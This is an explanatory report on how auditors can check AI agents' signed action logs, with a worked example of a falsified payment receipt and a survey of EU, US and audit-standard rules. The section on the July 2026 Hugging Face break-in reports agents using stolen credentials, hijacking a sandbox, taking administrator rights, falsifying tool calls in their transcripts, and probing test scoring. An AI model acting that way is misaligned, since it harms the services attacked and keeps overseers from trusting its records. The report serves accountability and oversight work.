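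Such a copy can exist for the traffic with the model, because the model's provider may store every call and the operator can't change what it has stored. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Each copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the comparison gave the same findings from either source. An auditor could therefore do the model side of the check without the firm's ledger.

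The provider's copies were less complete for the two harnesses tested later, which receive the model's replies as a stream. The provider returned copies of only 426 of their 584 calls (73%), although all of those matched. Dai and colleagues also retrieved copies from just one provider, using each call's identifier and within 24 hours. An auditor who arrives weeks later might find nothing. If the firm supplies the identifiers, it can leave one out. To prevent this, the provider would have to list every call on the firm's account, but the firm might have a second account.

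Even a full set of copies shows only the actions the model proposed. If the model generated a request for a €9,000 payment, the provider's copy contains the request but can't show whether the bank carried it out. And if the firm made the payment without using the model, the provider has no copy to give.

### Sequence numbers

Developers have also tried to detect gaps within the signed record. The simplest method is to number the entries, but a firm that signs its own entries can renumber them.

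*Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010), an internet standard, does this for syslog, a format in which servers and network devices send log messages to a collector. The sender regularly adds a signed message, called a signature block, that contains the fingerprints of messages already sent, so the collector can detect that one has gone missing on the way. The collector can't detect an event for which the sender never wrote a message. Likewise, a harness that writes no receipt for the €9,000 payment leaves no gap in the receipt numbers.

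*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the numbering away from the agents. Its premise is that "the record is produced by the suspects", so it places recorders, called witnesses, at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and the delegation of tasks. (These witnesses observe actions, unlike the witnesses that countersign a log's checkpoints.) Each one numbers the entries on its channel and sends fingerprints to a public log. If someone who controls part of the logging drops entry 4, the arrival of entry 5 sets off an alarm.

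The method works only for channels that have a recorder. A payment made through any other channel leaves no gap in the records, so Sardianos and colleagues want the operator to publish a signed list of covered and uncovered channels before the agent starts work. They concede that the method can't defeat a dishonest recorder within a single organisation, and can only expose one when its records conflict with another organisation's. If the purchasing firm runs all five recorders, it can leave the payment out of each. Nobody has yet built or tested the *HANSARD* design, and its cost at normal working volumes is unknown.

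Sequence numbers are more useful if they come from someone who has no reason to skip one. Suppose the bank numbered the payments from an account and the firm had to copy the bank's number into each receipt. Receipts numbered 1, 2, 3 and 5 would show that one was missing, and the firm couldn't renumber them without contradicting the bank's records. The agent would have to be the account's only user, since otherwise the firm could say a clerk had made payment 4. Like a hash chain, the numbers wouldn't show that the receipt for the day's last payment was missing.

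### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If it includes the number of receipts so far and goes to someone outside the firm, it works as a frequent checkpoint. It can also help detect receipts missing from the end of the day, which sequence numbers don't reveal.

The weakness is that the program reports on itself. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for agents that report their state to a server, warns that a compromised agent can send correctly formed heartbeats and false states indefinitely. A harness that wrote no receipt for the €9,000 payment would also leave it out of the count, and its heartbeats would look normal. The protocol therefore displays the agent's reports next to independent observations, so that contradictions are visible.

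A heartbeat can still make an omission harder to excuse. If a receipt is merely absent, the firm can say that its recorder crashed at 14:05. Suppose the harness has to sign a statement every ten minutes listing all payments since the last one. To hide the €9,000 payment, the firm must sign a statement at 14:10 that leaves it out. If the bank's records show the payment at 14:05, the firm has made a false statement under its own key and can no longer blame a crash.

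As with checkpoints, someone outside the firm has to receive the statements and follow up when one is late. That person also needs access to the bank's records.

### A gateway that every payment must pass

Zhao and colleagues' conditions are the minimum an auditor needs, and meeting them isn't always enough. To support a claim about every payment, the auditor needs something like a gateway that no payment can bypass, so that if the gateway's log has no entry, no payment was made. The auditor compares the log with the firm's receipts in both directions, as Dai and colleagues do with their ledger. A log entry with no matching receipt suggests that a receipt was omitted, while a receipt for a payment that isn't in the log suggests that it was invented.

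Several things have to be true of such a gateway:

- There is no other route. Dai and colleagues confined each GPT-5.5 run to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. That is good evidence against a harness trying to get out, but the firm administers its own network and could open another exit.
- The gateway stops payments when it can't log them. If it lets them through during an outage, the outage becomes the bypass.
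- Its log covers the whole period. In the teaching case by Zhao and colleagues, a firm loses an hour of its approval log while moving data to new storage. They return UNDECIDABLE for an email sent in that hour, because an approval may have existed, and report the lost log as a separate failing.
- The log identifies the agent, so that the auditor can tell its payments from a clerk's.
- The firm can't alter the log or the software that writes it.

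For payments from a single account, the bank already meets the hardest of these conditions, because money can't leave the account without passing through the bank. The auditor still has to find out whether the agent could pay from any other account.

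## Records signed by other parties to the action

The bank can show the €9,000 payment even if the harness never wrote a receipt for it, because the bank keeps its own list. Other parties outside the harness also see part of what the agent does:

| Party | What it sees | What it misses | Its ties to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service the agent calls, such as a supplier's web shop | The request and its own response | Who approved the request, and what the agent does elsewhere | None, a supply contract, or common ownership |
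| The bank | Every order for the account, including those it declines, and the login behind each | Whose money it was, whether a clerk shared the login, and payments through other banks | The firm is its client |
| The mail gateway | Sender, recipients, time and size of each message | Who wrote it, and messages that took another route | Often the firm's own server, or one that the firm's staff administer |
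| The model provider | The prompts, and the actions the model proposed | Whether the harness carried them out | The firm is its client, or they are the same company |
| The identity server | Each permission it grants, with its scope and expiry | Whether anyone used the permission | The firm usually runs it |

No single party can answer the auditor's whole question. The bank can confirm the amount of r4 but not the finance director's approval. The identity server might have a record of the approval, but if the firm runs that server, its record is only another statement by the firm.

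### A receipt from the bank

Most of these parties already keep logs, but the auditor has to ask for them and trust whoever passes them on. *Notarized Agents* describes a protocol called Sello, in which the service signs a receipt for each call and publishes it in encrypted form. The owner, meaning the person or company that deployed the agent, can then collect the receipts without asking the operator.

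Suppose the customer is the owner, the purchasing firm is the operator, and the bank supports Sello. The agent carries a token, a signed permission that it presents with each order. The token also contains the customer's public encryption key. For r4's payment, the protocol works as follows:

1. The agent sends the bank the order and the token. The bank checks the issuer's signature on the token.
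2. The bank makes the payment or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the fingerprints of the order and of its own reply, the result (success, error or denied) and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the customer's public key, taken from the token.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own key. Outside the encryption, it leaves a label for that key, the token's fingerprint and the address of a public log.
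6. It sends everything to the log and gets an inclusion proof back.
7. Later, the customer computes the token's fingerprint and searches the logs for entries that contain it.
8. For each entry, the customer checks the log's address, the inclusion proof and the bank's signature, after looking up the bank's key in a registry.
9. The customer decrypts the receipt and reads it.

The token contains the encryption key so that the firm can't substitute its own. If the agent could supply the key separately, the firm could have the bank encrypt receipts so that the customer couldn't read them. The issuer's signature covers the key, so changing the key invalidates the token.

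The standard fields don't include the amount, but the bank may add it in a field of its own. Otherwise the customer needs a copy of the order from the firm, or has to try possible amounts until one produces the right fingerprint.

Receipts take little computing time or storage. In a test on an Apple laptop, with a simulated log and no network, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. The signed envelope takes up 467 bytes, however large the order. A customer could therefore check 100,000 receipts in about half a minute and store them in 47 megabytes. A bank can send its receipts to the log in the background so that payments don't have to wait, but a crash before a receipt goes out could then leave a payment without one.

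### What the owner can still miss

One limit that *Notarized Agents* acknowledges is that the protocol can't record actions that don't involve a participating service. If the firm pays through a bank that doesn't support Sello, the log is as empty as if the agent had done nothing. One proposed remedy is for selected services to publish heartbeats even when the agent hasn't called them. Missing heartbeats would suggest that someone is blocking receipts, but they wouldn't reveal a payment through a bank that never issues receipts.

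A service, such as a bank, could also collude with the firm and sign a false receipt for €900, and the signature would be valid. Or it could encrypt and sign an old receipt again so that one payment looks like two. The owner's software therefore treats receipts as one event if the service, token, second, action and both fingerprints are the same. This could merge two genuine payments made in the same second, unless the bank's replies differ, for example because each contains its own transaction number.

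Search results may be incomplete too. A log with twenty matching entries can return only ten, and all ten will pass every check. This can happen without dishonesty. For example, Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, doesn't index the field that contains the token's fingerprint, so a search may need extra software. The customer could download the whole log, search several independent logs, or ask for a signed statement that the results are complete, though the current version of Sello doesn't specify how to get one.

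No service issues these receipts yet, which is the biggest obstacle. *Notarized Agents* puts adoption in 2026 at zero and concedes that services currently have no reason to take part. It suggests that payment for a service could be made conditional on a receipt, or that customers might pay more for services that provide them. Until services issue receipts, an auditor who wants the bank's record of r4 will have to get an ordinary statement directly from the bank. That is nearly as good for one dispute about five payments. Sello would be more useful when an agent calls hundreds of services and the auditor would otherwise have to write to each of them.

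### When the owner is also the operator

Sello's threat model assumes that the agent's owner and operator are different parties. The owner wants the truth, which the operator may be hiding. A firm that runs an agent for its own purposes is both owner and operator. If the purchasing firm obtains the token in its own name, the bank encrypts every receipt to the firm.

The firm still can't forge the bank's signature or change €9,000 to €900 in a receipt the bank has signed. But it now controls who can read the receipts. It can refuse to decrypt one, or claim to have lost the key, which would make all its past receipts unreadable. The auditor also needs to decrypt each receipt with the firm's key rather than accept a printout of the decrypted text, which the firm could have typed.

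An auditor can use the unencrypted part of the envelope to count receipts. *Notarized Agents* treats this part as a privacy leak, because anyone who knows the token's fingerprint can see which services the agent called. If the log contains five receipts from the bank under the firm's token and the firm decrypts four, the auditor knows to ask for the fifth. The firm could get around this by using a second token for large payments without disclosing it.

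The customer can avoid most of these problems by requiring in the contract that the token contain the customer's key. A bank could also encrypt each receipt to two recipients. *Notarized Agents* suggests making a regulator one of them, so that it could read receipts without the owner's cooperation, but nobody has built this.

### Receipts with two signatures

A bank's receipt protects the customer from the firm, but the firm still has to trust the bank. If the bank mistakenly paid €9,000 on an order for €900, its receipt might show an order for €9,000. A receipt signed by both the bank and the firm would settle which amount the firm ordered.

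Signet supports records signed by both the agent and the server. The agent signs its request. The server carries it out, then signs the agent's receipt together with its own response. The server's signature can also cover the outcome, such as executed, failed or rejected. Neither side can then claim that the other changed the request.

The value of the second signature depends on who made it. Signet's documentation offers co-signing "when you control both sides", and its proxy can add the second signature locally. If the firm runs the agent, the proxy and the server, it holds both keys, and the auditor learns no more from two signatures on r4 than from one. *Notarized Agents* lists Signet as having no receiver-side signing, although it also describes Signet servers that sign with their own key. Whether Signet should count as having receiver-side signing seems to depend on who runs the server,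 since the server's signature is independent evidence if the bank runs it but not if the firm does.

The order of signing also matters. The bank gets the firm's signature before giving its own, so it could make the payment and never co-sign. The firm could throw away a co-signed receipt it didn't like. Each side therefore needs to keep something it received from the other.

### Logs that commit to each other

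Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel worked out a way to do this in PeerReview, a system they published in 2007 for networks whose computers belong to different organisations. Every participant keeps a hash chain of the messages it sends and receives, and every message carries a signed commitment to the sender's chain. Simplified for the purchasing case:

1. The firm's software adds the order *m* to its chain as entry *k*, which gives the fingerprint *h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁, *m*), and signs the pair (*k*, *h*ₖ).
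2. It sends the bank *m*, *h*ₖ₋₁ and the signed pair. The bank recomputes *h*ₖ, which confirms that the firm has committed to a chain containing the order.
3. The bank enters *m* in its own chain and returns an acknowledgement with a signed pair from that chain.
4. Other participants, assigned to check the firm, collect the signed pairs and compare them with the firm's full log. They also feed the recorded inputs to a reference copy of the firm's software and check that it produces the same messages.

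Every message therefore also serves as a checkpoint. The bank receives the commitment along with the order, so the firm has no time to rewrite r4. If the firm later hands over a chain without the order, that chain contradicts the firm's own signature.

PeerReview distinguishes a participant that the evidence proves faulty from one that merely fails to answer, which the others treat as suspect until it answers. This requires at least one honest checker for each participant. The system can't detect misconduct that never affects an honest participant, so it would miss a payment through a colluding bank.

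Step 4 assumes that software always behaves the same way when given the same inputs. In 2010, Haeberlen, Druschel and two colleagues extended the idea to whole virtual machines, which they called accountable virtual machines. The machine records every input whose content or timing could change what the software does, and an auditor replays the recording on a clean copy. They used this to detect cheating in the online game Counter-Strike, where players run the software on their own computers and have a motive to alter it.

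A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, which can make an AI agent's actions hard to replay. If an outside company runs the model, though, the auditor could treat its recorded replies like any other incoming messages, replay the harness with them, and check whether it sends the bank the same order. The firm could still invent replies unless the model provider signed them. If the firm runs the model itself, the auditor would also have to reproduce the model's output, which means recording the random numbers and perhaps using identical hardware.

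### Matching the five payments

Without such a system, the auditor compares two separate lists, which is easier if matching entries share an identifier. Emirdag's record format has a field for references to outside systems, which could contain the bank's transaction number. The harness would then have to wait for the bank's reply before signing. Alternatively, the harness could put the receipt's name in the payment's reference text, where the bank would store it.

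Suppose that on 2 March the harness crashed just after sending the third payment, so that r3 doesn't exist. It also signed a receipt, which we call rX, for an order that the bank declined. The firm later changed r4 to €900. The auditor gets the bank's list directly from the bank and tries to match every entry in both directions:

| The firm's receipts | The bank's list | First result | What happened |
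|---|---|---|---|
| r1, €420, 09:30 | €420, 09:30 | Match | An ordinary payment |
| r2, €310, 10:15 | €316, 10:15 | Amounts differ | The bank added a €6 fee |
| None | €640, 11:40 | Only at the bank | The harness crashed before signing |
| rX, €150, 12:20 | None | Only at the firm | The bank declined the order |
| r4, €900, 14:05 | €9,000, 14:05 | Amounts differ | The firm falsified the receipt |
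| r5, €275, 16:20 | €275, 3 March | Dates differ | The order missed the bank's daily deadline |

Five of the six lines fail to match exactly, but only one involves fraud, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions. The bank's price list explains r2, and its booking rules explain r5. For rX, the auditor needs the bank's record of declined orders, which an ordinary statement leaves out. The crash is harder to confirm because the evidence for it probably comes from the firm. Still, the bank's record shows that the payment was within the limit, so the missing receipt doesn't affect the answer to the customer's question.

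The €9,000 entry does affect it. The firm might say that the agent ordered €900 and the bank made a mistake. The order as the bank received it would settle this, particularly if the firm had signed it.

Retries cause other innocent mismatches. If the connection times out, the harness may send an order twice and sign two receipts while the bank recognises the duplicate and pays once. The harness may also sign one receipt while the bank pays twice. Some banks combine several payments into a single line. The auditor should decide in advance how to treat fees, late bookings and duplicates, though the exemptions in the study by Dai and colleagues suggest that these rules will miss some innocent cases.

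Even when both lists are accurate, the firm can assign a payment to the wrong customer, as it could with an attested gateway. It can tell this customer's auditor that the €9,000 was for customer B, and tell B's auditor that it was for this customer. The auditor can prevent this by matching every payment in the account to exactly one customer, but must then look at other customers' payments. A separate bank account for each customer avoids the problem.

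### How independent is the second writer?

A second signature is only useful if the firm can't control it, so the first thing to check is who owns the system that signs. The firm can arrange for matching records from an in-house database, a subsidiary's payment service or a mail server that its own staff administer.

Where the second party got its information matters just as much. Emirdag requires the company that stores an operator's records to have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour, but that company knows only what the operator sends it. The bank earns fees from the firm, so it might not meet Emirdag's test, but it would be the better source on r4 because it moved the money.

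A party's interest in the fact being recorded also matters. A supplier who overcharged with the help of someone at the firm has a reason to confirm a false €900. The bank has little to gain from confirming it and a lot to lose. If both the bank and an unconnected supplier report €9,000, the firm would have needed to corrupt two organisations to hide that amount.

The more independent a service is, the harder it is to require signed records from it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations follow agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The paper is about controlling agents, but the distinction also applies to records. A single organisation can order all its services to sign receipts, including false ones. On the open internet,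 services are more independent, but nobody can make them sign. An auditor is probably best off where several organisations follow agreed rules, such as in a marketplace that requires receipts from companies the firm doesn't run.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face shows what two organisations can learn from separate records when nobody has planned to compare them.

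Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on more than 17,000 recorded events. These events let the company reconstruct the sequence of the attack and identify the credentials involved. The company couldn't tell which model the agents used, and it didn't name an operator.

Part of Hugging Face's evidence came from the agents' own logs. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which explains that the agents had used a hijacked sandbox on another provider's infrastructure as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from there and compared them with its own. It had these logs only because the agents had left them outside OpenAI's systems. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, draws on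 another source, more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories.

OpenAI's incident report describes how the two companies connected their investigations. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own systems, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. The credentials suggested a connection, and the server name and the account added to the evidence. By then, the attack had been over for a week.

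The two sides' records also led to different conclusions about the agents' motive. Hugging Face, the attacked service, inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a Redwood Research employee, drew on the agents' written reasoning and their messages to each other. It concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scoring worked. Hugging Face had no access to that reasoning, so the operator's records were better evidence of motive.

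The investigators depended on OpenAI for those records. OpenAI set the date range and supplied the data. The investigators could request more but couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that this removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it points out. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

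OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, selected because an agent had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

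That was a useful check for accidental gaps, but both sets of records came from OpenAI. If an agent's messages and its transcript were both missing, the comparison wouldn't reveal it. METR found no sign that OpenAI had withheld records this way. Redwood Research notes that confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report was outside the investigation's scope. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish their agents' traces, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. That would give outsiders more to examine, but the operator would still supply it.

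An honest operator may also need outside records, because its agents can tamper with the records it keeps. METR estimates that in over 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the servers behind the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, so METR can't rule out that the agents had changed some messages.

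Signed receipts from Hugging Face might not have led investigators to OpenAI any faster. The agents used other people's credentials, including 14 that one agent found in a public dataset. Under Sello, receipts for calls made with someone else's token go to the token's owner. The owners could have discovered calls they never made, but OpenAI would have received nothing. Once the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, they were no longer making the kind of call that a service writes a receipt for.

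## What laws, courts and auditing standards accept

Even after the auditor matches the firm's receipts with the bank's list, a regulator or court may have to decide the dispute. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules before anyone signed agent records, and none of those in the table requires the firm to sign r1 to r5. The rules do differ in who must hold the key or the records.

| Rules | Must the record be signed? | Who has to hold the key or the record? |
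|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI systems | No | The regulated company keeps the logs it controls |
| eIDAS, for electronic signatures and seals in the EU | No, but some seals bring legal presumptions | The signer must control the key |
| Federal Rules of Evidence, for US federal courts | No | Anyone, though custody can affect whether a judge trusts the record |
| Auditing standards | No | Anyone, but records from outside the company count for more |
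| SEC Rule 17a-4, for US securities brokers | No | The broker, with an outsider or a senior officer who guarantees access |

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Gomes Marques, the developer of Asqav, gives examples in Help Net Security, including agents that score credit applications, filter résumés or triage emergency calls. Paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the purchasing firm probably has no logging duty under it. That could change if its agent also decided which customers get credit.

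The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a watchlist. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

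Article 12 does not require signatures, fingerprints or an outside custodian. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, but the firm is not an unauthorised third party on its own servers.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* covers storage by the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. It must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the company that uses the system. So the audited company is the normal custodian, and under Article 21 a regulator who wants the provider's logs asks the provider for them.

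Six months is short for a commercial dispute. Unless another law or the system's purpose required a longer period, the firm could delete the record of its 2 March payment in early September without breaching these articles. A customer who complained in October would then find no record of the payment.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Gomes Marques puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is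 higher.

### Two unfinished standards

Companies will probably look to technical standards for the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that refers to it. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international committee supplies the technical foundation and the European one fits it to the AI Act. Once the Official Journal cites the European standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

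Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was final when Zhao and colleagues checked in late September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage. The other standard, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment in May and was still under approval. Its planned publication date is May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply.

Under the security clause in the draft of the international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an organisation must identify its own requirements for protecting the integrity and confidentiality of its logs. The clause doesn't mention signatures or key holders. The draft does allow a logging component to be an external service, so a company could have an outsider record its agent's actions.

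VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes the draft's rules on access. A governance scheme determines who can read, write or delete logs. Third parties may have access only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them. These rules protect logs from careless outsiders but do little about a careless or dishonest owner, who may well have written the governance scheme.

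The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", a definition borrowed from an information-security standard. Signed logs offer integrity only in the narrower sense that their entries are unchanged. A vendor could truthfully advertise integrity in this narrower sense even if the €9,000 payment was missing from the log, and a buyer who had read the European draft might think the vendor had ruled out such omissions.

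Two other provisions could help the customer. The draft counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so a missing heartbeat might count as an event to log. If a possible harm is irreversible, the company must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months.

### What AIMS and AIUC-1 add

AIMS (AI Identity Management System) is a September 2026 draft on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. An IETF working group has adopted it, so it has more standing than the individual drafts on receipts, but it is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

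As Zhao and colleagues report, AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to have at least seven fields. These seven include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A conforming record of r4 could therefore show that the agent requested a payment but omit the amount and the payee. AIMS is stricter about approvals. A confirmation in the agent's own interface isn't an authorization by itself, and has to be bound to a permission from the server that issues them.

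A hash chain that the firm signs and stores reveals tampering by anyone except the firm. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose that standards bodies have each operator name a second writer, such as a gateway, to log every class of consequential action, and routinely compare the two records.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for certifying AI agents. Kuan told Help Net Security that it now requires tamper-evident logging of running agents, and that insurers have begun to ask about such logging. Kuan's product offers it, so he has an interest in the demand. But he also points out that SOC 2, a widely used security report on service companies, requires an independent auditor, and that vendors who offer only their own logs are asking customers to trust them.

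### Do signed logs meet the purpose of Article 12?

Gomes Marques argues in Help Net Security that logs must be tamper-proof to meet the aim of Article 12, though he grants that the words "tamper-proof" don't appear in the article. A regulator may ask a company six months later to prove that nobody modified a log, and he thinks a log that people could have altered unnoticed has an evidentiary value of "zero". He concludes that a system will satisfy the article's aim if it signs a receipt for each action with a key that the agent can't reach, and links the receipts so that others can check them.

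Zhao and colleagues argue that Article 12 logging is not sufficient. The article requires companies to record events, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. They don't deny that a company can comply by keeping a signed log, but they argue that a compliant company may still be unable to support its claim that a person approves every email or that every payment was within a limit.

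Gomes Marques has the better case if the aim is the monitoring that Article 12 describes. A company that wants to notice its credit agent drifting has little reason to falsify its own log, and signatures, which the article does not require, would protect that log from intruders and some employees. Zhao and colleagues are right when a customer accuses the company, because the operator can still hold the key and leave out receipts.

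Courts regularly accept unsigned business records, so "zero" is also an exaggeration. An unsigned entry for €9,000 in the firm's own log would still be damaging evidence against the firm.

### Seals and timestamps under eIDAS

The EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services, known as eIDAS, attaches legal consequences to signing. It reserves the term "electronic signature" for those made by natural persons and calls a company's equivalent an "electronic seal". The signature that the harness puts on r4 is therefore legally a seal.

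Any seal is admissible, in the sense that a court may not refuse it solely because it is electronic or falls short of the highest grade. An advanced seal has to meet four conditions:

1. It is uniquely linked to the company.
2. It can identify the company.
3. The company can, with a high level of confidence, use the key under its own control.
4. Anyone can detect a later change to the sealed data.

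The third condition is stricter for a person's advanced signature, because the key must be under that person's *sole* control. A qualified seal is an advanced seal that the company makes with a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, so a seal made with the firm's Ed25519 key on an ordinary server isn't qualified. A qualified provider may also hold the key on the company's behalf, so eIDAS permits outside custody but doesn't require it.

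If several companies could use the key, a seal made with it would be weak evidence of which one had sealed r4. eIDAS is about who issued a document, so it treats the firm's control of its key as a merit. The auditor also needs to know whether the document is true, and reasonably worries about that control because the firm can seal whatever it likes.

Qualified services bring legal presumptions, which means that a party who disputes the presumed fact has to produce evidence against it:

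| Service | What a court presumes about r4 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or advanced seal | Nothing | Origin, integrity, time and truth |
| Qualified seal | The firm is its origin, and nobody has changed it since | When the firm sealed it, and whether it is true |
| Qualified timestamp | The stated date and time are accurate, and the data is unchanged since then | Who wrote it, and whether it is true |
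| Qualified electronic ledger | Its place in the sequence is correct, and it is unchanged | Whether it is true, and whether every payment has an entry |

A qualified seal would make r4 harder for the firm to disown, because the firm would need evidence to support a claim that a thief had sealed it. But if the firm sealed a €900 version a month later, the same presumptions would apply to that version, because it also came from the firm and nobody has changed it since. A qualified timestamp on each version would show which came first, unless the firm had both stamped on the day of the payment.

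The 2024 amendment to eIDAS added qualified electronic ledgers, which only qualified providers may run. They are the closest eIDAS equivalent to the outside logs that the receipt drafts rely on, but the legal presumption covers the order of the entries, not whether any are missing.

A qualified electronic signature from the finance director would be better evidence that the director approved the €9,000 than the director's name in the firm's receipt. It has the legal effect of a handwritten signature.

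### The firm's records in a US court

If the customer sued in a US federal court, the judge would first have to decide whether the jury may see the receipts. Under the rule against hearsay, a party generally can't use a statement made outside the courtroom to prove that the statement is true. Whether the rule excludes a receipt depends on who offers it as evidence.

Suppose the customer offers r4 to prove the €9,000 payment. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement isn't hearsay when its opponent offers it. The rule also covers statements by people the party authorised, and by its employees about their work. The customer has to show that the statement is the firm's, which the signature helps to do, but doesn't have to show that it is reliable. This makes sense here because a firm seldom invents a record that hurts it.

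If the firm instead offers r2 to prove that this payment was within the limit, it needs a hearsay exception, usually Rule 803(6) on business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The firm must also have made such records as a regular practice and kept this one in the course of a regular activity. Even then, the judge can exclude r2 if the customer shows that the source of the information, or the way the firm prepared the record, indicates a lack of trustworthiness.

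Key custody matters most at this last step. The customer could show that the firm's administrators were able to sign new receipts with old dates. But a 2014 amendment made explicit that the burden is on the customer, and the mere possibility of falsification may not persuade the judge. A checkpoint with an outsider or a matching bank record would make the firm's answer much stronger.

Courts also consider why a record was made. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), which predates the current rules, a train driver gave an account of a crossing accident two days after it happened, and died before the trial. The railway wanted to use his account as evidence, but the Supreme Court held that it wasn't a record made in the regular course of business, because such reports were useful mainly "in litigating, not in railroading". A court should therefore be more likely to admit receipts that the firm uses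 every day to reconcile its accounts than a set it produces after a complaint.

Under Rule 803(7), if a company regularly records a kind of event, the absence of a record can help to prove that the event didn't happen. The firm could argue that there was no sixth payment because no receipt for one exists. The customer can again object that the circumstances make the records untrustworthy, most obviously because the firm can omit receipts.

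A receipt may also fall outside the hearsay rule, because the rule covers statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker placed automatically by Google Earth wasn't hearsay, since no person had made the assertion. The time that the harness writes in r4 might be treated the same way, but the approver's name probably wouldn't be if an employee had typed it in.

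The party offering a machine's record must still show that it is authentic. Since 2017, two rules have allowed a written certification to do this in place of a live witness, provided the other side gets notice and a chance to examine the material:

- Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that a record came from an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result.
- Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person certifies that data is a true copy, normally because its fingerprint matches that of the original.

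Neither rule requires a signature on the record or an independent certifier, so the firm's own engineer could certify r2. The certification establishes only authenticity. In the drafting committee's example, certification can establish that a spreadsheet came from the computer, but the opponent can still argue that the information in it is unreliable. The presumptions in a Vermont law on blockchain records similarly cover authenticity, the time of recording and the person who made the entry, but not the truth of the contents.

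A federal court also does not readily punish a firm for a receipt that never existed. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell the jury to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable, but only if a party should have preserved it for the lawsuit and intended to deprive the other side of it. The rule can apply if the firm deletes r4 after the customer sues, but if the harness never wrote r4, the firm had no receipt to preserve.

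The Post Office prosecutions in England show the risk of courts trusting an operator's records too readily. Since 2000, English courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office used data from its Horizon accounting system to prosecute branch managers over missing money. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could insert transactions into branch accounts without the branch manager's knowledge. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024. Like an AI operator's customer, the branch managers needed evidence held by the other side to rebut the presumption.

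### How auditors rank evidence

Courts mostly decide what evidence a jury may see and leave the jury to decide how much to believe. Auditing standards give more guidance on how reliable evidence is. Under AS 1105, the US standard on audit evidence for listed companies, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside it. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is also more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. The international standards contain similar principles.

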